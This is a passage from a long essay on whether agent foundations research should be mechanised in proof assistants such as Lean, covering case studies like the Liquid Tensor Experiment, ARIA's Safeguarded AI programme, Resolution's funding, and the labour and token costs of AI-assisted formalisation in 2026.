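The author also concedes the main premise of the case for waiting, which is that theoretical AI safety is held up more by a lack of good definitions and conjectures than by a lack of proofs, and is "more in the pre-formalization stage". For example, nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system. The author still hopes that AI systems will settle some mechanised conjectures, but sees much of the project's value in building skills and infrastructure for a time when more capable AI systems produce mathematics that people need some way to trust.

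Mechanising a result for practice can help later work. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) describes mechanising a theorem about debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Irving called the theorem fairly simple and the work a fun exercise, but it put the basic setting into Lean, where others could use it to mechanise later results.

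### Unwritten assumptions

Anyone who proves a theorem in Lean has to state every assumption the proof depends on, but ordinary papers often omit some. Commelin and Topaz (2023) collect examples in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*. Some communities take for granted that all rings are commutative. Hassler Whitney called a function smooth if it had one continuous derivative, whereas most mathematicians now require derivatives of every order. Authors also cite the proof of a lemma when its statement is too weak for their purpose. Lean prevents this because later work can use only the statement.

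A paper in agent foundations might say that an agent takes the best action. To turn this into a function from payoffs to actions in Lean, the researcher has to assume that there is at least one action and that some action has the highest payoff. They also have to say which action the agent takes in a tie, or that the choice is arbitrary.

Dougherty objected that noticing an assumption is the hard part. Lean helps when a proof needs the assumption, since nobody can complete the proof without stating it. It doesn't help when the assumption is already part of the definitions, as when a researcher writes payoff as a function of action, because no later proof will have to state it.

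Philosophy has a precedent for mechanising a contested theory. Edward Zalta's abstract object theory is a metaphysical theory that distinguishes ordinary objects from abstract ones. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017), in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory*, represented it in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and discovered a new paradox involving the theory's two kinds of complex terms. In *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019), the same three report that the encoding also let them examine the effects of varying the axioms and led to changes in the theory itself. Before this work, Zalta and Paul Oppenheimer had reconstructed Anselm's argument for the existence of God with three premises and discovered, with the help of a theorem prover, that one was enough.

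Mechanisation can also introduce errors. Kirchner and colleagues encoded Zalta's theory by building a model of it in Isabelle/HOL, but a statement can be true in a model without following from the theory's axioms. Kirchner therefore derived the axioms from the model once and then restricted later proofs to those axioms. Anyone who encodes a theory of agency through a model would need to take similar care. Zalta's theory resembles agent foundations in being abstract, disputed and difficult to test by experiment. But it already had axioms, so the case shows that mechanising can improve a formal theory. It is weaker evidence that mechanising helps anyone find one.

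### Proofs that people need not take on trust

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, became an advocate of proof assistants after finding mistakes in his own work. *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky 2014), a set of lecture slides, describes a paper he wrote in 1992–93. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research. Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was false only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper while Pierre Deligne checked every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications.

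Another mistake lasted longer. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a result in 1989, and Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998. Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear who was wrong, and Voevodsky kept believing the result until 2013. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it looks like arguments they know to be correct.

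In a field as small as agent foundations, a check that doesn't depend on readers would especially help newcomers. Other researchers could build on an unknown author's theorem once they were satisfied with its statement.

AI-written proofs strengthen this argument. Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. Kontorovich would not rely on it, because finding the faulty paper would mean checking them all, and would prefer a system that produced ten papers a year with mechanised proofs, provided a mathematician could read the formal statements well enough to confirm what they mean.

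### Univalent foundations

Some advocates go further and claim that working in a proof assistant helps people find definitions. Univalent foundations, which Voevodsky developed in response to his mistakes, seems at first to support them. It treats each type as a kind of space, its elements as points, and a proof that two elements are equal as a path between them. There may be more than one such path. Quanta Magazine's *Will Computers Redefine the Roots of Math?* (2015) gives the example of two apples and two oranges. There are two ways to pair each apple with an orange, and each way is a different proof that the sets match. Voevodsky's univalence axiom says, roughly, that equivalent types are equal, so mathematicians can transfer anything proved about one to the other.

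More than thirty researchers spent 2012–13 working together on homotopy type theory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Their book, The Univalent Foundations Program's *Homotopy Type Theory* (2013), explains that they did much of the material first in a proof assistant and only later "unformalized" it for human readers. PlanetMath's *Informal type theory*, which gives the same account, credits proof assistants with helping people discover new proofs as well as check old ones. Voevodsky told Nautilus that using a proof assistant was like playing a video game, and that he could tell it to try something he knew was wrong to see what happened.

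But the central ideas came before the code. According to Quanta Magazine, Voevodsky had his main insight in late 2005 and worked out the univalence axiom and a model of the theory by 2009. He began his library for the proof assistant Coq in February 2010, and he writes in *An experimental library of formalized mathematics based on the univalent foundations* (2014) that he based it on intuition he had already gained from the models. He had been thinking about computer verification since 2002, as *An introduction to univalent foundations for mathematicians* (2017) recounts, and wanted foundations that would suit it, so proof assistants did influence the theory earlier. Even so, he found the main definitions by thinking about mathematics, and the proof assistant became most useful when he and others had to learn and extend the theory.

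In *What's so HoTT about Formalization?* (2015), Michael Shulman explains how proof assistants helped with homotopy type theory. The theory was new to everyone, so researchers had few reliable intuitions and were less confident in their informal arguments. Shulman developed an intuition for it by experimenting in a proof assistant, which reported mistakes at once. The proof assistant also saved time on bookkeeping. To prove something about all natural numbers by induction, one proves two smaller statements. For some of the theory's types there may be ten or more, and it can take a long time to work out what they are on paper, whereas a proof assistant lists them automatically.

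Agent foundations is also short of reliable intuitions. Its researchers would not be the first to mechanise a theory they expected to change. Homotopy type theorists did so even though their 2013 book warned that the final theory would almost certainly look different. The effort required is harder to compare. Homotopy type theory is so close to the logic of proof assistants that, as Shulman says, one can start without a library and soon be doing interesting mathematics. Even so, he thought mechanising it took a lot of effort and stressed that nobody needs a computer to work on the theory. Most work on abstraction or learning needs probability theory first, and the de Finetti project showed how much of that can be missing from a library. The five-and-ten problem, which concerns programs and provability, is probably closer to homotopy type theory in this respect.

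### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The Liquid Tensor Experiment mechanised a single theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist. The two had proposed that mathematicians replace topological spaces, the usual setting for ideas such as continuity, with objects called condensed sets. They needed the theorem to show that the new objects also work for analysis with real numbers. In *Liquid tensor experiment*, the original challenge, Scholze explains why he wanted a machine to check the proof. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with it, and he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake might never be found. He also knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong, because an earlier proof of his had convinced some top mathematicians before he found a fatal mistake in it.

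Johan Commelin, who led the project with Adam Topaz, had asked Scholze to say publicly that the work mattered. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Commelin feared spending two years on the proof and then being told that people already knew the theorem because Scholze had proved it. Scholze published the challenge on 5 December 2020. The team reached its first major milestone the following June and finished on 14 July 2022, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022). Some fifteen people contributed over about nineteen months.

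They confirmed the theorem and learned something about its proof. Scholze wrote that he had been unable to keep all the objects in his "RAM" when he was looking for the proof, and that Lean had really helped in finding a way through it. Commelin says in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* (2022), a talk about the project, that his attempts to understand the proof on paper had all failed. With Lean keeping track of side conditions and changed definitions, he could concentrate on one lemma at a time. When the team listed the properties they needed from a complicated Breen–Deligne resolution, they found a simpler object that behaved similarly. Scholze also said in 2021 that he had not understood why his argument worked until the team mechanised some convex geometry. He then realised that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers.

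Mechanisation therefore produced at least one new definition, the simpler object, but the definitions at the centre of the theory came earlier, on paper. Clausen and Scholze had first hoped to use ordinary measures to define completeness for real vector spaces. The Ribe extension, a known example, ruled this out because it combines two spaces that satisfy the definition into one that does not. They replaced the definition with a family of "liquid" ones, one for each number p between 0 and 1, and proved their theorem about those before Scholze issued the challenge.

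The team's way of working may be more useful to agent foundations than its result. Commelin and Topaz call it spec-driven development. A researcher who wants a new definition first writes a specification, which lists the properties the definition should have, and leaves the definition and the proofs as placeholders. They then check that the specification is enough to prove the theorem they care about, break the work into simpler parts and repeat the process for each part. Commelin points out that changing a specification takes much less work than changing a whole library. His team adjusted several definitions before anyone had proved much about them, and then divided up the proofs. They still had to rework some large proofs and libraries later, which he says was painful.

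This method suits researchers who know what properties a concept should have before they can define it, and *Deconfusion* describes agent foundations in these terms. In other respects, univalent foundations is more like agent foundations than this project is, because the project began with a complete written proof of one agreed statement and Scholze was available throughout to explain it. The project is a closer model for mechanising a result that already has a written proof, such as the theorem about natural latents. Someone looking for a definition of agency has no such proof and would have to begin with a list of properties.

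## Why ARIA and Resolution are paying for formal tools

Anyone who starts from a list of properties still needs a language to write it in. Lean can express almost any list, but each researcher must decide how to represent an uncertain environment or a system with inputs and outputs, and two researchers' choices may not fit together. Some funders and researchers therefore take a third position, which is to leave individual theories alone for now and fund languages and tools that many theories can share. A definition of agency may last only a year, but most candidate definitions will need probability, a way to describe systems that change over time, and a way to join small systems into larger ones. The largest attempt to build such a language is a £59 million British programme whose aims have little to do with agent foundations. Resolution, a new non-profit with a much broader idea of what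 counts as a tool, has a $160 million grant and an agent foundations team.

### ARIA's plan and its change of course

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds ambitious research for the British government. Its Safeguarded AI programme began under David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, Dalrymple (2024) points out that companies test AI systems with a finite set of questions, or ask skilled people to provoke bad behaviour, and learn little about situations that nobody tried. He therefore wanted a proof that the probability of harm stays below an agreed limit in every situation within a precisely described, possibly infinite range.

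The plan was to build a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of an electricity grid, for example, and state what counts as safe. Other AI systems would train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that it was safe in the model. A simple, verified program would check the proof, and people would switch the controller on only if the proof passed.

ARIA planned to give one non-profit £18 million for the machine learning, but its *Safeguarded AI* archive of funding calls now lists that strand as cancelled. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so it made less sense to pay for specialised AI systems when general-purpose ones would soon have most of the same abilities. Applications were about to close, but Dalrymple thought ARIA would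 probably choose none of the teams, so it stopped the competition.

By May 2026 Nora Ammann was the programme's director. Her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, moved the £18 million to tools. It also gave up on an early international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, which had come to look less likely. The programme now tries to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now rely on. The programme ends in late 2027.

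ARIA is betting that AI systems will become good at finding proofs without its help, and that the scarce thing will be a language for telling them what to prove. People who want to mechanise early make much the same bet, but they would write down particular theories rather than develop a language.

### One language for many kinds of model

In its 2024 call for theory proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks for a "dissertation-length definition" of languages for three kinds of object. A world model describes mathematically how some part of the world behaves. A specification states which behaviour is acceptable. A proof certificate is evidence that a system meets its specification, in a form that a simple program can check. ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and estimated £1.9 million for the second phase.

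Engineers already have many modelling languages, including differential equations, Markov processes (systems that move at random from state to state) and Petri nets (which track resources as they pass through a process). Models of real systems mix these languages. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes power demand in a grid model, and the people who build the two models may not know each other's mathematics. Dalrymple's goal is a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people define their own kinds of model and can still connect them, rather than a single modelling language or a master list of the kinds of thing in the world.

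The framework is meant to use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects, arrows between them and the rules for joining arrows end to end. These rules don't depend on what the objects are made of. If a system is an arrow from its inputs to its outputs, then connecting two systems means joining two arrows, whether each system contains a differential equation or a computer program. Ammann is betting that circuits, Petri nets and the tree structures of programs are all diagrams of this sort, so one framework can represent them all.

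*Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024) summarises a March 2024 workshop where participants tried to make this precise. One proposal used double categories, which have two kinds of arrow. One kind represents systems, and the other translates between interfaces, for example by replacing a detailed description with a coarser one. Specifications would have a similar structure, and a certificate would amount to a map from a system to its specification. The hope is that proofs will then combine in the same way as systems. An engineer with certificates for a battery and a charger could derive one for the pair, and after replacing the charger would redo only part of the proof. Whether safety proofs for components combine in this way was still an open question when the programme began.

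The language also has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Sometimes a probability distribution fairly describes what people know. In other cases, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, no single distribution is justified. ARIA's starting point for combining the two is the credal set, a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members.

With ordinary probability, a programmer can swap two unrelated random steps without changing the result, but with the usual mathematics of credal sets the order can matter. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and an opponent, about whom nothing is known, calls heads or tails. If the opponent calls first, the call is right with probability one half. If the opponent calls second, and may have seen the coin, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Participants at a workshop in December 2023 found this dependence on order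 "very inconvenient". By March the programme's researchers had identified a version in which the order makes no difference, though they did not yet know how well it would work in practice. The definition underlying the shared language was therefore changing as ARIA prepared to fund it.

### A robot near a staircase

An example much simpler than anything ARIA has in mind shows how the three kinds of object fit together. A robot is n steps from a staircase, on a floor that, for simplicity, has no far wall. Every second its controller moves it one step further from the stairs, but with probability p it slips and ends up one step closer instead. p depends on how wet the floor is and may change from second to second. We know only that it is never more than 1/10. The distance, the rule for moving and the range of p make up the world model.

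The specification requires that a robot starting five steps from the stairs have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever falling down them, however p varies within its range. Dalrymple's sample specification uses the same limit and counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI system had done nothing. A robot that did nothing would stay where it was, so every fall counts here.

For the certificate, give each distance a danger score V(n) = (1/9)ⁿ. The score is 1 at the stairs and shrinks quickly further away. The average score one second later is

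p × V(n − 1) + (1 − p) × V(n + 1) = V(n) × (9p + (1 − p)/9).

The last bracket is 1 when p is 1/10 and less than 1 when p is smaller, so the score never rises on average. It starts at (1/9)⁵, or 1/59,049, so its average at any later time is at most that. A robot that has fallen has a score of 1, so the probability that it has fallen is also at most 1/59,049, which meets the specification.

A person or an AI system had to find the number 1/9, but the checker only has to confirm one inequality. Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale. ARIA funds a project on such certificates, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham. For complicated systems, the score may be a neural network trained by an AI system. Nobody has to trust that AI system, because the checker verifies the score, just as Lean's kernel checks a proof regardless of who wrote it.

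The range of p matters too. A modeller who used only the value 1/20 would calculate the probability of a fall as about 1 in 2.5 million. If the floor stayed as wet as it could be, the true probability would be about forty times higher.

### The comparison with Codd's databases

Dalrymple and Ammann both compare the language they want with the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd, a computer scientist at IBM, published in 1970. Programs at the time often had to follow the paths by which a machine stored its records, so reorganising the storage could break them. Codd proposed that people treat data as tables and ask for what they want with a few operations, such as selecting rows or joining two tables on a shared column. The database system would work out how to find the data. The query language SQL grew out of this idea.

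Codd's relational model does not define a customer, so a company can change its own definition by changing its tables, without changing the relational operations or the software that implements them. ARIA hopes that world models can be changed just as freely. But the company still has to rewrite any query that used the old tables. Similarly, if theories of agency shared a language, the tools would still work after a definition changed, but theorems about that definition might have to be proved again.

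Codd also benefited from the huge amounts of data businesses already kept, which made it fairly clear what a database had to do. ARIA has similar examples in power grids, phone networks and clinical trials. Agent foundations has far fewer examples that everybody accepts as agents, so it has less to test a language against.

### What ARIA leaves out

ARIA has funded agent foundations as theory, without setting out to mechanise its theorems. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, most of them in computer science or applied category theory. One is Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", which is now listed as closed. In its call for proposals, ARIA asked for success criteria that could in principle be encoded in Lean, but did not ask applicants to encode them. It was not yet seeking proposals to build software, though it made an exception for people who develop theory in a proof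 assistant.

The two efforts overlap most clearly in how they represent uncertainty. Dalrymple's plan cites a structure from a 2021 computer science paper, made of sets of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, which allows for processes that never finish. Kosoy and Alexander Appel had independently discovered much the same structure as part of infra-Bayesianism, motivated only by AI safety. Mathematicians took the equivalence of rival definitions of computation as a sign that they had the right concept. The fact that two groups with different purposes arrived at nearly the same structure is weaker evidence of the same kind, and it makes the structure a good candidate for a shared library.

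They are also both interested in systems made of parts. An agent and its environment are two connected systems. ARIA wants its language to be able to express the claim that a coarse model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one. Fernando Rosas at the University of Sussex has a funded project to find abstractions of world models at several scales, which is close to what people in agent foundations ask about concepts.

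But ARIA's language will not solve the problem of embedded agency. Dalrymple's sample specification compares two versions of a world model, one with the AI controller in a certain slot and one with "do nothing" in the same slot. This treats the agent as separate from the world, like a person playing a video game. That is a reasonable simplification for the controller of a power grid, but in agent foundations it assumes away the difficulty, which is that an agent like the one in the five-and-ten problem is part of the world it reasons about.

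### Resolution's bet on automated theory

Resolution spends its money on people and computing rather than on a new language. It launched in June under the name Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*) and announced its current name two weeks later. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies learning theory to alignment. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had earlier used Lean to mechanise a theorem about debate.

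The grant comes from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. According to Resolution, $108 million of it is base funding and the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing the work needs. Resolution is spreading the money over several approaches to alignment, including learning theory, ways for AI systems to supervise one another, and agent foundations, in the hope that at least one will succeed.

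In an interview with Tom Reed for the podcast 80,000 Hours on 29 June, Irving argued that AI systems may automate theory sooner than experiments, because the correctness of a proof is a "purely verifiable reward" and models are best at tasks where somebody can check the answer. People would look for definitions and ways to model the problem, while AI systems would generate conjectures, prove them or find counterexamples, and run numerical experiments. Irving suspects that some of the missing definitions are fairly shallow, since few strong mathematicians have looked for them.

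Resolution did not mention Lean in its launch post, although this sounds like a plan to use it. It wrote of having models do "(informal) mathematics". It expected the early work to resemble AI-assisted programming, with people and machines building a large object together, and suggested that a model from one family could check the work of a model from another. An informal proof is a less reliable reward than a mechanised one, because a person or model has to judge it. For Irving's argument to carry much weight, Resolution will probably need a proof assistant for at least some of its theorems. The founders may be content with less, since they wrote that even a "pseudo-proof" is worth hundreds of experiments, and that even after a formal proof about a toy model, an experiment could add confidence.

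They also said that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are worse at it than the best human researchers. They were not confident that automation would work in time.

The agent foundations team joined Resolution later. Its members are Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists projects on concepts, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. The team joined partly to try to speed up its research with AI. "It's not clear to me how much this will help us," Gillen writes, "but it's worth trying." Gillen adds that joining is not an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

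Gillen's doubt deserves some weight, because few people know the field better and the team will have plenty of computing power to try with. It fits the case for exploring informally, since a project on the nature of trust may go a long time without a conjecture to give a prover. Still, Gillen was guessing before the team had tried, and other parts of Resolution have questions that are easier to state. One approach, for example, has been producing conjectures in complexity theory that outside specialists might settle.

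### Can a shared language come too early?

If a common language builds in the wrong idea of a system or of uncertainty, every theory written in it will contain the mistake, and people who have written models in it will be reluctant to switch. Thurston feared that mathematicians who formalised their work would end up on standards commissions, and ARIA's theory strand is somewhat like one. ARIA planned to decide in March 2025, based on early results, whether to fund a second phase from September 2025 to September 2026, in which researchers would move from exploration to a single solution. ARIA's call warned against approaches with "substantial conceptual friction" with probabilistic or causal modelling.

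Ammann replies that the base is flexible. Hard-coding any one modelling language would, in Ammann's view, "prematurely cap the scope" of what people could do with the base, so users should choose the language themselves. The funding call also let researchers change problems after a discussion with the programme director, and Dalrymple expected them to do so as often as every quarter or even every month.

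This answers the objection better for some changes than for others. Someone could add a second robot to the floor near the staircase, or widen the range of p, without changing the base. Uncertainty about mathematics is harder to accommodate. An agent may be unsure whether a long calculation will come out as 7, but the answer is the same in every possible history of the world. Every probability distribution over histories therefore assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to the answer being 7, so using a set of distributions does not help. A modeller could store the agent's guesses as numbers in its memory, but the language would handle them like temperature readings and would include no theory of what makes a guess reasonable, such as logical induction.

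Lean avoids this problem by assuming almost nothing about the subject. A new theory of agency is unlikely to force a change in Lean's logic, but users have to build or import everything else. A language with built-in concepts of systems and uncertainty saves them more work, but more of its assumptions could be wrong. For agent foundations, the safest parts to share are those that other people need anyway, such as sets of distributions and rules for connecting systems, because engineers would still have a reason to maintain them if the field lost interest.

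General-purpose AI made ARIA's machine learning strand redundant in under two years, and it could also make ARIA's modelling language redundant. If AI systems learn to translate reliably between modelling languages, a common one will be less useful. Ammann expects AI agents to be the language's heaviest users, and argues that they need better infrastructure than today's proof assistants, which were designed for people. ARIA wants a database that stores definitions and proofs as structured objects and can require a proof before accepting a new entry. Many agents could work on rival versions in separate branches, and the database would keep a record of failed attempts. Researchers who often replace their definitions could use such a database even if they didn't need the modelling language.

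## What mechanisation costs in labour and money

ARIA and Resolution have tens of millions to spend, but a researcher who wants to mechanise one agent foundations paper mostly needs time. Somebody has to learn the proof assistant, write the definitions and statements in it, prove the statements, and keep the code working as Lean and Mathlib change. AI systems have made proving much less work and have removed most of the need to learn to write Lean. They have helped less with definitions and statements, because a person still has to decide what those should mean. Upkeep is harder to judge because there are few good measurements of it.

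### Before AI systems wrote the proofs

The oldest measure of the labour involved is the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal text divided by the length of the informal text it translates. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed one of the first languages for machine-checked mathematics in the late 1960s. Around 2000, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk calculated a factor of about four for several texts, after compressing the files so that long names and blank space would not count.

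Mechanisation took much longer than typing out four times as much text would. In 2008 Wiedijk estimated that mechanising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. Textbooks leave out steps that a trained reader fills in without noticing, and a proof assistant needs all of them.

Mechanising research mathematics could take many years. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, describes the Kepler conjecture as the claim that the usual way of stacking oranges in a supermarket has the highest possible density. When Thomas Hales launched Flyspeck in 2003 to mechanise his proof of the conjecture, he thought it might take twenty years of work. The team finished in 2014, and 22 people signed the paper reporting the result.

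A project that finishes quickly can also take a lot of labour. In November 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets that grow very little when one adds their elements together. Tao and a couple of dozen volunteers then mechanised the proof in three weeks. If each volunteer averaged ten hours a week, they spent about 700 hours, or more than four months of one person's full-time work. Agent foundations researchers would struggle to assemble a team like that or the one behind the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

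### Projects in 2026

*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maryna Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan launched the project on Viazovska's sphere-packing theorems in March 2024. Over nearly two years, people wrote about 22,000 lines of definitions and statements, according to *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026). The Lean community's account says the team was amazed when Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., later filled thirty gaps, including a version of a contour integral that had held them up for months.

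EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that in February 2026 Gauss finished mechanising the eight-dimensional proof in five days, work the team had expected to take another six months. Gauss then mechanised the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, using only the original paper. Math, Inc. (2026) puts the total for both proofs at about 200,000 lines. EPFL gives that figure for the 24-dimensional proof alone, but Scientific American gives about 120,000, which fits Math, Inc.'s total better.

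Smaller projects are closer to what an agent foundations researcher might attempt. Ilin, a mathematician, wrote no code but supervised AI systems as they mechanised a new theorem about plasma at equilibrium. The Lean proof was ready before the final draft of the mathematics paper. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) describes a similar project in a neighbouring subject. That project took about a month on a $200-a-month subscription. The student whose account UW PLSE published used Claude to mechanise a paper about rounding numbers. Garg used OpenAI's Codex to build a library that covers eleven economics papers.

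Others have tried to automate the whole process. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) mechanised the main theorems of seven papers, most of them in theoretical computer science. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) mechanised twenty papers on mathematical optimisation, and *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) mechanised a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages. In August Anthropic had Claude mechanise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

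AI companies price their models by the token, a fragment of a word. In the table, "list price" means what the tokens would have cost without a subscription.

| Project | People's time | Lines of Lean | Cost of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sphere-packing proofs (Math, Inc.) | A team's work over nearly two years, then about three weeks of AI | About 200,000 | Not known |
| Plasma theorem (Ilin) | About 50 hours over ten days | 10,445 | $200 paid; about $6,300 at list price |
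| Rounding paper (UW PLSE) | Nearly two workdays | Over 5,000 | Over a third of a weekly token limit |
| Eleven economics papers (Garg) | Active monitoring, hours not known | 388 to 142,131 per paper | About $900 per paper at list price |
| Main theorems of seven papers (Soltani Moakhar and colleagues) | Not known | 5,713 and 14,831 for two of them | About $1,200 paid; $438 to $4,527 each at list price |
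| Twenty optimisation papers (Bai and colleagues) | Review by four experts, hours not known | 110,910 | 2.2 billion tokens |
| Graduate textbook (Gloeckle and colleagues) | One week of running time | About 130,000 | About $100,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Occasional instructions over 11 days | 13 million | About 6 billion output tokens |

Garg's figure is an average, from a bill of $16,416 that also covers several unfinished papers.

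People paid far less than the list price. Garg, who received a free subscription from someone at OpenAI, says an academic budget could cover the work only because OpenAI subsidises it so heavily. If the subsidies end, the list price is the better guide. Open models put some limit on how far costs could then rise. *LeanFlow* (2026) estimates that running one on a university's own machines costs 0.48 Swiss francs per million input tokens and 1.44 per million output tokens. At those rates Ilin's project would have cost about 1,400 francs, though a different model might need more tokens for the same work. Bai and colleagues found that, on three papers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 3.4 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6-Terra to prove the same statements.

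Gloeckle and colleagues say that their cost of $200 a page matches or undercuts what human experts would be paid for the same work. They must have assumed faster experts than Wiedijk did, because at his rate a page takes a week, and a week of a specialist's time costs far more than $200. At that rate, the textbook would have taken one person about ten years.

At the upper end, Claude's run on the Fermat project may have cost between $1.4 million and $3.6 million at list price. This estimate assumes that its six billion output tokens cost $30 or $75 per million and made up about an eighth of the bill, as in Garg's and Ilin's calculations. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, who has £1 million over five years for his own project on the theorem, wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than that. It probably did at list price, but Anthropic pays less than list price to run its own model.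 Serious mathematics can also be mechanised on a much smaller budget. Anthropic researchers mechanised Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days with three personal subscriptions.

### How much code a page needs

The twenty optimisation papers fill 411 pages, so formalising them took about 270 lines of Lean per page, compared with about 260 for the textbook. If a printed page holds 45 lines, the formal text is about six times as long as the printed text. This is not far from Wiedijk's factor of four, although Wiedijk compared compressed files.

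A paper's de Bruijn factor depends heavily on how much of its background somebody has already mechanised, so averages are a poor guide to any one paper. Among the optimisation papers, mechanisations range from 84 to 680 lines a page. Wiles's 129-page paper on Fermat's Last Theorem took about 100,000 lines a page, because Claude also had to mechanise much of the literature that the proof depends on. In Garg's library, the classic paper by Gale and Shapley on stable matching took 388 lines, because the shared code already covered matching. A paper on surge pricing for drivers took 142,131 lines, many of them for equilibrium conditions that involve continuous probability.

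Bai and colleagues first built a supporting library from part of a textbook on convex analysis, and their costs per paper do not include that work. Agent foundations has no equivalent library yet, so the cost of mechanising the first few papers would have to include building one.

### Where the savings are

Learning Lean used to be a serious obstacle. In *Embracing AI and Formalization*, Alper (2025) describes trying to fit it around research, a book, teaching and administration, and finding Lean difficult even to install. Alper gave up on learning alone and set up a group to learn with students and staff. Ilin and Garg wrote no Lean, but a person who directs an AI system still has to read the code. Garg shows the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing actions under uncertainty, and admits to being unsure whether it is exactly right.

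Proving has changed the most. Bai and colleagues' system proved every statement in all twenty papers, and both models they compared completed the same 81 proofs. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, had an AI system mechanise two research problems, one without help and the other after a one-sentence hint. The savings are greatest when a complete written proof exists. Garg set some papers aside because GPT-5.5 could not fill in steps their authors had left out.

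Mechanising a conjecture costs more when it has no proof yet. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that attempted 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each solution cost roughly $10,000.

AI systems can also write definitions and statements cheaply. On the three papers for which Bai and colleagues report the two separately, GPT-5.6-Terra used 22% of its tokens on statements and 78% on proofs. Deciding what to write takes more labour. In the rounding project, the AI agent proved the simplest theorems in less than an hour, then spent the vast majority of its time on problems caused by imprecise definitions in the paper. The student had to settle these problems, once after talking to a co-author.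 Mathlib did not contain everything Ilin needed to state the plasma theorem, and about half of the finished code consists of definitions and other supporting material.

The same pattern appears when the mathematics is old and settled. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematician who guided an AI system through a known theorem about partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum of smaller ones. The mathematician sent 28 messages, mostly to approve definitions or approaches that the system had proposed, and confirmed every new core definition. An author in agent foundations would have to think harder before approving anything, because the right definition may not exist yet.

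Upkeep begins once the proofs are finished. A project can stay on the version of Lean it started with, and many do, but then it cannot easily share code with newer projects or benefit from fixes to Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean 4.33.1 mark a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.34.0-rc1. Bai and colleagues used version 4.30.0-rc2, so to get the fix, somebody has to update all twenty projects and repair whatever the update breaks.

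AI systems should be good at such repairs, since each has a clear error message and test of success. But they can also add to the work. In the rounding project, Claude kept using commands that are deprecated in newer versions of Lean, and had to replace them afterwards.

How much upkeep a researcher has to do depends largely on who owns the code. Mathlib's contributors update everything in Mathlib when Lean changes, so a researcher who gets a definition accepted there hands over most of its upkeep. Someone else has to maintain code that Mathlib doesn't accept. Anthropic says that the Fermat code is not yet in a form Mathlib would take, and Garg calls EconCSLib "AI Slop", messier than a person's version would be. The size of such code also adds to the expense. Buzzard found that, on a machine with 96 cores, the Fermat proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib.

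### An estimate for a ten-page paper

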